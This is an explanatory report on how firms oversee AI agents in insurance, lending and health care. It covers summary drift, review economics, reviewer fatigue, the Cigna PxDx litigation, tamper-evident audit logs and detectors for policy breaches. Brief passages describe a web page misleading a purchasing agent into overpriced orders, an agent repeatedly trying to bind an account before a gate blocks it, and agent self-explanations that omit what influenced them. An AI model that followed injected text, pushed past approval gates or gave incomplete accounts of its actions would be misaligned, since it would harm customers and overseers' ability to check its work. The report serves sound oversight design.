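Even a careful reviewer can make the wrong decision if her file has lost the facts that matter. This is context collapse, and Kurady and colleagues illustrate it with an account that an underwriter must review before the insurer binds it. At intake, an agent records five important facts:

- The class code, which affects the rate, is ambiguous.
- Nobody has verified the sprinkler certificate.
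- A large past loss is still under investigation.
- There was a gap in cover between earlier insurers.
- The broker mentions pending litigation.

Read as a whole, the submission supports referring the account. Three more steps then prepare it for the underwriter:

| Step | What it leaves out | Drift from its input |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the file with outside data | The sprinkler certificate, because the outside data supplies a protection rating | 0.06 |
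| Condense it into a risk profile | The gap in cover and the litigation, which aren't rating factors, and the words "under investigation" beside the $180,000 loss | 0.08 |
| Write the underwriter's file | Everything important except the ambiguous class code | 0.07 |

The underwriter sees one of the five facts and accepts the account. Each step stays within the workflow's tolerance for drift, which stands for how far a summary moves from the text it condenses. Measured against the original submission, however, the drift is 0.19, enough to change the decision from refer to accept. (The three steps add up to 0.21, but the total distance can be smaller than the sum if some changes partly cancel out.)

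Kurady and colleagues made up these figures as an illustration and don't define how to measure drift. Their table and text also differ on which facts remain after the risk profile, but both show the same one reaching the underwriter.

The checks miss the problem because each one compares a summary only with the text its step received. Kurady and colleagues add that even the most sceptical underwriter would reach the same decision, since the facts she needs aren't on the page. They are mostly right, but she might wonder why the workflow sent her an account whose only oddity was an unclear class code. Stating the reason for the referral at the top of the file would help her ask that question.

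### How often a summary changes a decision

Kurady and colleagues draw their evidence from *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study used 300 sections of quarterly filings in which large American companies discuss their results. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, reduced each section to a short list of points, about 4% of the original length. Two other models then read the originals and the summaries and judged whether the outlook for the shares was negative, neutral or positive.

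The models' judgement based on the summary differed from their judgement based on the original in 31.5% of cases. Some of that is chance, because the models also changed their judgement in 7.0% of cases when they read the original again. On 297 transcripts of investor calls, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

The summaries of the filings tended to include headline results but omit the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. This context made up 25% of the facts in the originals but only 9% in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues put the missing context back into the summaries that had changed a judgement, it restored the original judgement in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts did so in 16% to 19%, so the missing context itself explains perhaps a fifth of the changed judgements.

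Telling the model to keep caveats and comparisons lowered the share of changed judgements from 31.5% to 21.2%. Longer summaries helped less. In a smaller test with summaries of 5 to 40 points, the share stayed well above that for rereading.

These results show that a summary can read as accurate and still lead to a different decision. They don't show how often an underwriter would be misled, because the judges were language models, the texts were company filings, and each text was summarised only once, whereas an underwriting workflow might have three rounds of summarising.

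### Showing the reviewer the source

Kurady and colleagues recommend that the insurer keep the original submission and use it to make the decision again before binding. They concede that this costs nearly as much as making the decision without automation. The repeat check could be worthwhile for a $6 million factory but probably not for a corner shop.

Cheaper measures can recover some of the lost facts. The insurer can have each step summarise the original documents, so that omissions don't build up. It can also put every fact flagged at intake in the underwriter's file, with a link to the passage it came from and the reason any later step dropped it. In the example, that would add five lines to the file, but the list would not include anything the intake agent missed.

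The insurer could also have a model decide the case twice, once from the summary and once from the original documents. Lee and colleagues describe a commercial forecasting product that does something similar. If the summary changes the decision, the product writes a more careful summary, and if the decision still differs, it uses the original document. For accounts where the difference remains, an insurer could send the underwriter the full documents.

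A link to the source helps only if the underwriter follows it. The gate can block her approval until she has opened the linked passages, but it can't verify that she has understood them.

### When a review pays for itself

Reviews cost money and delay cases, so a firm has to choose which cases get one. Darapaneni and colleagues start from the same simple condition as the gate's lower cut-off, that the expected harm must exceed the cost of a review. To allow for errors that the reviewer misses, the condition becomes:

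```
share of errors caught × chance of an error × loss from an error
    > cost of the review
```

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its decisions wrong and a review costs $40:

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Review pays if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2,000 |
| 60% | $3,333 |
| 20% | $10,000 |

The loss here is the cost of the mistake, which is usually much less than the amount insured. An insurer that wrongly agrees to cover a $6 million factory doesn't expect to lose $6 million, because the factory probably won't burn down.

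The threshold depends heavily on the share of errors that review catches, which is hard to know. If the insurer assumes 60% when the true figure is 20%, it will lose money on average on reviews of cases with a possible loss between $3,333 and $10,000. It can estimate the share by planting known errors in a few files, or by having a second person review a sample without seeing the first decision.

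Agents can also repeat a mistake quickly. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, text on a supplier's web page misleads a purchasing agent, which places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. They therefore add a term to their model for errors that spread among unreviewed actions. If the average harm from an unreviewed action is 30% of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy in this model is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. If the harm is 80% of the cost, the cheapest policy is to leave only 8% unreviewed. Under the simple condition, the firm would review nothing in either case. These percentages depend on how fast errors are assumed to spread, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated the model's parameters for a real agent.

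Legal duties override the calculation. Darapaneni and colleagues treat them as a constraint, so an agent may not make any of the affected decisions alone, however much a review costs. One reason is that the firm's own losses are a poor measure of the harm, because a wrongly refused patient may suffer badly while the health plan saves money. A low average error rate also doesn't excuse a plan that skipped the clinician's review in one case.

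### How many cases reach a person

A cautious policy can create a lot of work for human reviewers. Darapaneni and colleagues wrote a sample policy for agents and applied it to 84 combinations of seven kinds of action, six monetary values and two sources of instruction (the agent's user or text the agent had retrieved). The policy let the agent act alone in 7 combinations, sent 42 to a person and refused 35.

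Under this policy, orders, payments and deletions always need a person's approval when the user asks for them, because the agent can't undo them. When the instruction comes from retrieved text, the agent may not take any irreversible action, and even reading a record needs review. (Darapaneni and colleagues also write that an agent may read and draft at any value on a user's instruction. That alone would make 12 combinations, so their description doesn't match the count of 7.)

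The policy requires human review for 42 of the 49 combinations it doesn't refuse, or 86%. This percentage doesn't measure the workload, because some combinations are more common than others in practice. Suppose a firm's agents propose 10,000 actions a day and each review takes ten minutes. If the actions were spread evenly over all 84 combinations, 5,000 would need review each day. That is more than 800 hours of work, which would take over 100 people. If the agents could take 97% of the actions alone and the other 300 went to review, the firm would need about seven reviewers. The firm could find its real workload by testing the policy on last month's actions.

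Human review can cost far more than running an agent's language model. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites McKinsey figures for a banking customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, and language model usage made up 20% to 25%.

### What happens to reviewers

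Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as they see more cases. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents for public software projects, carried out by 400 repeat reviewers over about seven months in 2025. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

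Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. The agents' submissions didn't get smaller either.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less. But better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the study that may have improved their code. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't show whether reviewers became careless or had good reason to trust the agents more.

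In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what would happen if reviewers tired. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. Software scored the risk of 125 possible actions by a coding agent and sent the riskier ones to the reviewer. Of the 125 actions, 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or a block.

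| Reviews before she tires | Share of actions to send for the best result | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse in all three cases. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, so it isn't evidence about real people. The simulation also gives all the work to one reviewer, whereas a firm could hire a second. Still, the result suggests a problem with setting thresholds. If the insurer lowers its threshold to $3,333, its reviewers will get more cases and may catch fewer errors in each, and reviewing the smaller cases may then cost more than it saves.

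Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both. Because the study only covered reported problems, it doesn't show how often approvals fail overall.

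Attackers have exploited the same weakness in sign-in systems. Darapaneni and colleagues describe attackers sending login prompts until the victim approves one, as happened at Uber in September 2022.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long-term use of agents also erodes the skills that reviewers need. Reviewers who no longer do the work get less practice and know less about each case, so they are less able to step in when the agent fails. Mitchell et al. recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, preserving their professional skills, and adding deliberate pauses to the software. They also cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An insurer could therefore have the manager record her view of an account before she sees the agent's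 recommendation. However, this is a position paper and doesn't test how well these measures work with agents.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that human review can weaken long before a failure reveals it. A firm could track how often its reviewers overrule an agent, but a falling rate could mean either that the agent has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking its work carefully. Planting errors in the agent's output helps to distinguish the two, because reviewers who still catch them are probably paying attention.

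None of these studies observed underwriters, loan officers or physicians. Professional duties and personal liability may make them more careful than people who review public code, but they may also have longer review queues.

### The Cigna litigation

Concern about doctors signing off refusals in bulk predates AI agents. In July 2023, patients sued the American health insurer Cigna over software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". They allege that Cigna used it to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that Californian law requires, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In a later court filing, *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna 2025.05.23 JOINT SCHEDULING REPORT* (2025), the plaintiffs say Cigna's physician reviewers used the software to deny thousands of claims "en masse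 without meaningful medical review".

If the allegations are true, a gate that checked only for a physician's sign-off might have passed every refusal. A stricter gate could require a separate approval for each claim after the physician had opened that patient's record. That would make bulk refusals much slower, but a physician could still click through the records without reading them.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. On 30 March 2025 a federal judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denial of benefits, with permission to amend them, but allowed the lawsuit to proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet adds that the judge accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The two sides were still gathering evidence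 on 24 August 2026, according to their filing *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

### Which cases should people approve?

A firm could require approval for every consequential action. This is the easiest policy to verify, because any such action without an approval is a breach. It suits decisions that are rare, irreversible or reserved by law for a professional. When there are many such actions, the firm needs either many reviewers or very short reviews. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of this approach.

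Matching approval requirements to risk lets reviewers spend their time on the cases where a mistake would matter most. The Business Times piece suggests that a person might judge suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new counterparties, while an agent assembles documents on its own. It also says the industry needs evidence on which checkpoints catch serious problems and which only add delay.

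Choosing which cases to review is difficult because something has to rate the risk before a person sees the case. In Turan's test, the software could catch every dangerous action only by also sending the reviewer nearly all the safe ones. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and a threshold such as "losses above $250,000" is much clearer. But the same error can make an account riskier and hide that risk from the check that triggers review. For example, if the words "under investigation" are dropped from an account's file, the account might never reach a person.

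Checking a random sample afterwards can find such errors. If a reviewer examines 300 of the policies the agent bound alone and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%, provided she would have noticed any. She also has more time, because no broker is waiting for her answer. But sampling can't stop a bad policy from taking effect, so it suits decisions that the firm can reverse or where a mistake would do little harm. It also can't satisfy a rule that requires approval before the firm commits.

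Another model can screen cases before people see them. In Roy and Singh's underwriting test, a critic model prevented most of the agent's wrong recommendations to bind. But good screening makes each human review less valuable. If it cuts the agent's error rate from 2% to 0.5%, a $40 review that catches 60% of the remaining errors pays for itself only if an error would cost more than $13,333. Reviewers may also become less alert if they rarely find anything wrong.

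A screening model may miss the same problems as the agent, so disagreement between them is more informative than agreement. Lee and colleagues found that when two models summarised the same document, their summaries led to different judgements about a quarter of the time. An insurer could refer an account for human review whenever two models reach different decisions on it.

The insurer will probably need to combine these approaches. It should keep individual approval wherever the law or its own authority rules require it, use expected losses to set thresholds for other cases, and check a sample of the decisions that no person reviewed. A screening model should be able to add accounts to the manager's queue but not remove them. Its mistakes would then waste some of her time, but they couldn't cancel a required referral.

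## Records that allow a run to be checked afterwards

Suppose that a year after the insurer bound the furniture maker's policy, an auditor checks whether the run followed the three rules. She can't tell from the policy itself, so she has to rely on what the insurer recorded at the time.

### What an auditor needs

| Record | What she can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every event in order, with its time and who or what started it | Whether the approval came before the quote |
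| The documents as they arrived | Whether the claims really add up to $310,000 |
| The value each gate read, and its provenance | Whether the gate tested the final total or an early one |
| The policy version in force | Whether the threshold was $250,000 that day |
| The approver, her authority and the file version she opened | Whether a manager approved the current file |
| Evidence that nobody has altered the record | Whether she can rely on the rest |

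The auditor needs both the documents and the value that the gate read, because threshold laundering shows up as a difference between them. If the gate read $210,000 and the documents add up to $285,000, the order of events shows whether a claim arrived late or an earlier step dropped one.

*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in regulated customer service, keeps a history that its software can add to but not rewrite. The history shows whether the simulated customer, the agent or the surrounding software started each event. Without that, a customer's confirmation could look the same as one the agent entered itself. The history also includes blocked attempts by the agent to submit things it may not submit directly. An insurer should keep these too, because an agent that tried to bind an account four times before the gate stopped it needs attention even though no policy was issued.

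Kekatos and colleagues want twelve facts recorded for each event, including who acted, with which tool, on what object, and whether a value came from a trusted source. The twelve facts cover much of the table, but an insurer would have to add the policy version.

A firm can't count on recovering missing approvals later. Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages in the 483 STAC attack sequences for words of approval and found them in 70, compared with 6 when they looked only at tool names. The approval came before the harmful step, and so could have authorised it, in only 3 sequences.

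Software can make changes to a record detectable by giving each entry a digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used to calculate the next. The insurer could still hide an edit by recalculating the fingerprints from that entry onwards, so it should regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor. This method can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or reveal an event that the software never recorded.

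### Software logs and agents' explanations

Most software keeps logs, but developers usually design them for finding faults. A typical entry might record that a request to the quoting system succeeded in 340 milliseconds, but not the loss total or the approver's name. Tools made for agents, such as Langfuse and LangSmith, reconstruct whole runs. However, according to Kurady and colleagues, these tools evaluate the parts of a run individually and don't test policies that cover all of it.

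An agent's explanation of its own decision is weaker evidence because it is another output of the same model, so it can repeat the mistake behind the decision or omit something that affected it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agent records, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that influenced it. For example, the loss runs support the furniture maker's total of $310,000. A broker's remark that the client is in a hurry may have led the agent to skip a document, even though the remark supports no figure. The agent's explanation could cite the loss runs correctly and leave out the remark. The insurer can keep the explanation, labelled as the agent's own account, but shouldn't use it to establish what happened.

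Sprung also distinguishes a record that only describes what a model did from one that forms part of the mechanism that allowed the action. In Sprung's design, the bank's systems carry out only authorised actions, so an action with no authorisation on record points to a failure of the control itself, whereas a gap in an ordinary log might mean only that the logging failed. Sprung separates these records from evidence about a model's general behaviour. A test showing that an agent refers 99% of heavy-loss accounts helps a bank decide whether to use the agent, but doesn't show whether it referred a particular account.

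### The detector

Kurady and colleagues propose a detector that tests complete runs for compositional violations. It has four stages, shown here with the account whose $75,000 claim arrived after the loss gate:

1. **Collect the events.** The detector captures prompts, tool calls, approvals, changes to the agents' memory, replies from outside systems, retries and handovers. It numbers them in order, converts them to a common format and links each one to the raw record.
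2. **Rebuild the state.** It works out what the insurer knew at each point. The account had $210,000 of losses when the gate ran and $285,000 when the quote went out. A separate store supplies the policies, exceptions and versions.
3. **Evaluate the policies.** It asks whether each step passed its own check and whether the run as a whole kept the policy. Here every step passed, but the run broke the referral rule.
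4. **Identify the breach.** It compares the value at the quote with the value the gate read, and classifies the run as threshold laundering. Each type of violation has its own comparison, and the detector flags patterns that fit none of them for further analysis.

The detector must never check a run using a shortened history if the policy depends on the full one. For example, a detector that keeps only the last fifty events of each run would miss a manager's approval at event 12 of an 80-event run and report a breach that never happened. If it kept the approval but dropped a later amendment, it would pass a run that broke the rule.

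The second principle is to recalculate every guarded quantity from the source documents, using the policy's own definition. The detector can't rely on a field called "total losses", because an agent may have filled it in before the last claim arrived. A gate may still use a short list of running values for speed, as Kaptein and colleagues suggest. The later check can recalculate that list from the full history and show whether the gate used the right numbers.

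The detector also reports which part of the workflow was responsible, but in Kurady and colleagues' own account of authority creep, no single component is at fault. When a run shows authority creep, the detector should list every removal and the reason for it, so that the insurer doesn't repair only one component.

The September 2026 paper describes a design for the detector but reports no test of it, so it gives no figures for missed breaches, false alarms or running costs. Kurady and colleagues list test environments and shared datasets among their future work.

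### Comparing a run with the prescribed process

Researchers worked on checking records against rules long before firms used AI agents. *Process mining* studies business processes through the event logs that software leaves behind. One branch, *conformance checking*, compares recorded runs with a model of how the process should go. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes three main groups of techniques. Rule checking tests separate requirements, much like the formulas for the approval rule. Token replay moves markers through a diagram of the process and notes where a recorded event doesn't fit. An *alignment* matches the recorded run with the permitted run most like it. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) calls alignments the state of the art and reports that leading vendors of process mining tools have built conformance checking into their products.

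An alignment goes through the two runs side by side. As *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) explains, each recorded event either matches a step in the prescribed process or has no counterpart there. A prescribed step may also have no counterpart in the record. The best alignment is the one with the fewest mismatches. A common way to turn this into a score is:

```
score = 1 − mismatches / (events in the record + steps in the shortest permitted run)
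```

For a referred account, the insurer prescribes four steps: refer, approve, quote and bind.

| Recorded run | Mismatches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refer, approve, quote, bind | None | 1 |
| Refer, quote, bind | One: the approval is missing | 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 |
| Refer, quote, approve, bind | Two: the approval is missing before the quote, and there is an extra one after it | 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 |

The run with the late approval scores lower than the run with no approval, even though a manager looked at the account before the insurer was bound. The score counts differences, and a misplaced approval counts as two while a missing one counts as one. The insurer could give a missing approval more weight, but for a firm limit it should check only whether the run kept the rule. The alignment is then useful for showing where a run went wrong.

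Averages hide breaches even more. If 990 of 1,000 runs are perfect and ten skip the approval, the average score is still 0.9986, even though the insurer has sent ten quotes that it should have held.

Comparing only the order of events would also miss threshold laundering. The insurer's process lets an agent quote automatically when losses are below the threshold. The account with the late claim followed that path exactly (test the losses, quote, bind), so it would score 1. The checker needs the recalculated total to find the breach, because it shows that the account belonged on the other path.

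The prescribed process has to come from the firm's rules, not its habits. *Stochastic Alignments* (2025) gives the example of an auditor examining an unusual travel permit. Requests normally go to the travel administration, the budget owner and the supervisor, and sometimes to a director. The study's software learned this process from past cases. It then gave the auditor two ways to compare the permit with the process, one that found the fewest deviations and one that also considered how common each path was. The second can help her work out what the staff probably meant to do. But if staff had routinely skipped the budget owner, the omission would look normal in a process learned from their records.

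The same caution applies to *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which builds compact flow diagrams from recorded agent runs in milliseconds. The study uses the diagrams to predict an agent's next step, predict failures and stop runs early. An insurer could use such a diagram to find unusual runs for an auditor to read, but it would still need its own rules to decide which were breaches.

Elkoussy and Perez apply conformance checking to agents more directly, using procedures written in advance. Rules about the order and number of calls carry about 73% of the weight in their compliance score, so that one early arithmetic mistake doesn't ruin the score of a run that otherwise followed the procedure. In training they also used a measure much like an alignment, with a penalty of 1 for a missing, extra or wrong tool call and 0.5 for the right tool with the wrong details. An insurer would want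 different penalties, because binding the right account at the wrong insured value should count for more than 0.5.

### Where a later check fails

Better analysis can't recover deleted evidence. If a data-cleaning component erases one of an account's two exceptions instead of marking it as removed, the detector finds only the other and, like the router, classifies the account as needing no escalation. Kurady and colleagues say that authority creep is then undetectable in principle. An insurer therefore has to change its cleaning components before it buys a detector.

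Events can also be missing from the record or out of order. Suppose the approval system records an approval at 10:00:02 and the quoting system records the quote at 10:00:01. If the two clocks can differ by three seconds, nobody can tell from the times which came first. The quoting system can show that the approval came first by recording the approval's identifier, which it could only have had if the approval already existed. Outside tools that send no record of their actions leave larger gaps.

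A run's records can also omit what the agent retrieved from memory. For example, an agent working on an earlier account might have stored a note that a certain broker always overstates losses, then used it when reading the furniture maker's loss runs. The trace of the furniture maker's run might contain the documents and the wrong total but not the note. The insurer should record what an agent retrieves from memory as well as what it writes there. These records still won't include reasoning that the model never outputs.

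Even with complete records, recalculating a total means reading the documents again, and the second reading can be wrong too. For example, a claim dated one day inside the five-year period is easy to exclude by mistake. If the detector uses the same extraction model as the workflow, it may well misread the same blurred figure in the same way and report that the totals agree. The risk is greater for judgements, such as whether an exception is material. The insurer can use a different model for the detector, and have people who haven't seen either result judge a sample of the cases.

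### When the answer is "inconclusive"

Kurady and colleagues accept that incomplete records will make some verdicts inconclusive. A checker should pass a run only if the run complied under every possibility the record leaves open, and report a breach only if it broke the rule under all of them. The two clocks leave the order of events uncertain, so without an approval identifier the checker can't pass the run or report a breach.

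Missing information doesn't always make a check inconclusive. Suppose an agent quoted an account without a referral, and one page of the loss run is unreadable. If the readable claims add up to $260,000, they already exceed the referral threshold, so the account needed a referral whatever the page contained. If they add up to $240,000, claims on the unreadable page could take the total over the threshold, so the verdict is inconclusive.

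Firms have to report inconclusive runs separately. Suppose a check of 1,000 of an insurer's automatic quotes finds 12 breaches and 150 inconclusive runs. The true breach rate is between 1.2% and 16.2%. Counting the inconclusive runs as passes would give 1.2% and reward the insurer for keeping poor records. A large share of inconclusive runs is a reason to improve the logging, and an auditor could treat it as a failing in its own right.

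### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the article lists minimum log contents, including who verified a match. It sets no such minimum for credit or insurance, so a lender's log could meet the general requirements and still omit the value that a gate read.

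Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. The high-risk duties in both articles don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest but, as Sprung points out, banks are choosing their designs now. A bank that leaves approvals out of its traces in 2026 will find it expensive to add them later.

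Britain may require more detailed records of human review. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026. According to EthicAI, a British firm that assesses how organisations use AI, the draft would have firms document how people were involved in each decision. They would have to review the decision before it takes effect, and occasional spot checks would not count as meaningful involvement.

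### Keeping records and deleting them

Data protection law also limits what a firm may keep. Under the GDPR, a firm may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The furniture maker is a company, but its loss runs may describe a worker who lost two fingers in a saw, and the GDPR covers his data. He can ask the insurer to erase it. The insurer can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for legal claims, but the possibility that an auditor may someday want to see his medical details is a poor reason to keep them indefinitely.

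Six months will often be too short for an audit, though. An auditor who arrives after a year would find nothing, and disputes over insurance claims can start much later. The insurer therefore has to set and justify its own retention periods, probably different ones for different parts of the record. It could keep the events, gate values and approvals for years, with code numbers in place of names, and delete the medical details sooner.

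Deleting a document is much easier if the software stores it only once. Agents often receive the same document in many successive prompts, so a log of every full prompt repeats details of the worker's injury across dozens of entries. If the log instead contains a reference to the document and its fingerprint, the insurer can delete the document without breaking the chain of fingerprints. After that, nobody can recalculate the losses from the source, so the insurer should run the full check before it deletes anything and keep the result with the policy version the check used.

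Kurady and colleagues say that the costs of storage and recalculation grow with the length of the trace and the number of guarded quantities, but they give no amounts. They suggest moving old records to cheaper storage and evaluating some policies in batches. Storage is probably the smaller cost. An insurer that handles 100,000 accounts a year and keeps 25 megabytes for each adds 2.5 terabytes a year, which costs roughly $50 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Having a model reread every document would cost far more, as would having staff examine the results.

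### What a later check can still put right

A check after the commit point can't make the run compliant. If a manager reviews the account the day after the quote is sent and is happy with it, the insurer has lost nothing, but the record should still show that the approval was late. Backdating the approval would hide the fault that allowed the quote to be sent without it.

How far the insurer can correct the mistake depends on what has happened since. It can usually withdraw a quote the broker hasn't accepted. Once the policy is in force, the insurer generally can't get out of it by citing an internal limit the broker didn't know about. It might cancel with notice if the terms and the law allow, buy reinsurance (cover for its own losses), or correct the price at renewal. None of this helps if the factory has already burned down. A health plan can overturn a wrongful refusal and pay for the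 treatment, but a patient who went six weeks without rehabilitation may never recover the lost movement.

EthicAI recommends that firms classify actions by whether they can be undone, and use stricter controls for those that can't. Firms can also use this classification to decide when to run later checks. A nightly check would find the $285,000 account while many of the day's quotes were still open, but an annual audit would find it after the policy had expired.

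False alarms also do less harm at this stage, because they take a reviewer's time but don't delay a customer. Kekatos and colleagues consider their general rules too prone to false alarms to block actions, but suitable for selecting runs for people to examine.

A later check can also change what a firm owes its customers. If a British lender finds that its loan officers were approving an agent's recommendations without considering them, the decisions count as solely automated, whatever the files record. The lender should therefore have told the applicants and let them contest the result. It can still do so, and reconsider the loans it wrongly refused. EthicAI wants firms to set response times for such appeals, name the person responsible for acting on them, and look for patterns across cases.

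One breach usually means there are others. After finding a late claim on one account, the insurer can search its traces for every account where a document arrived between the loss test and the quote, recalculate the loss totals, and send any account above $250,000 to a manager. If it kept only the final policies, it would have to reopen every account it quoted.
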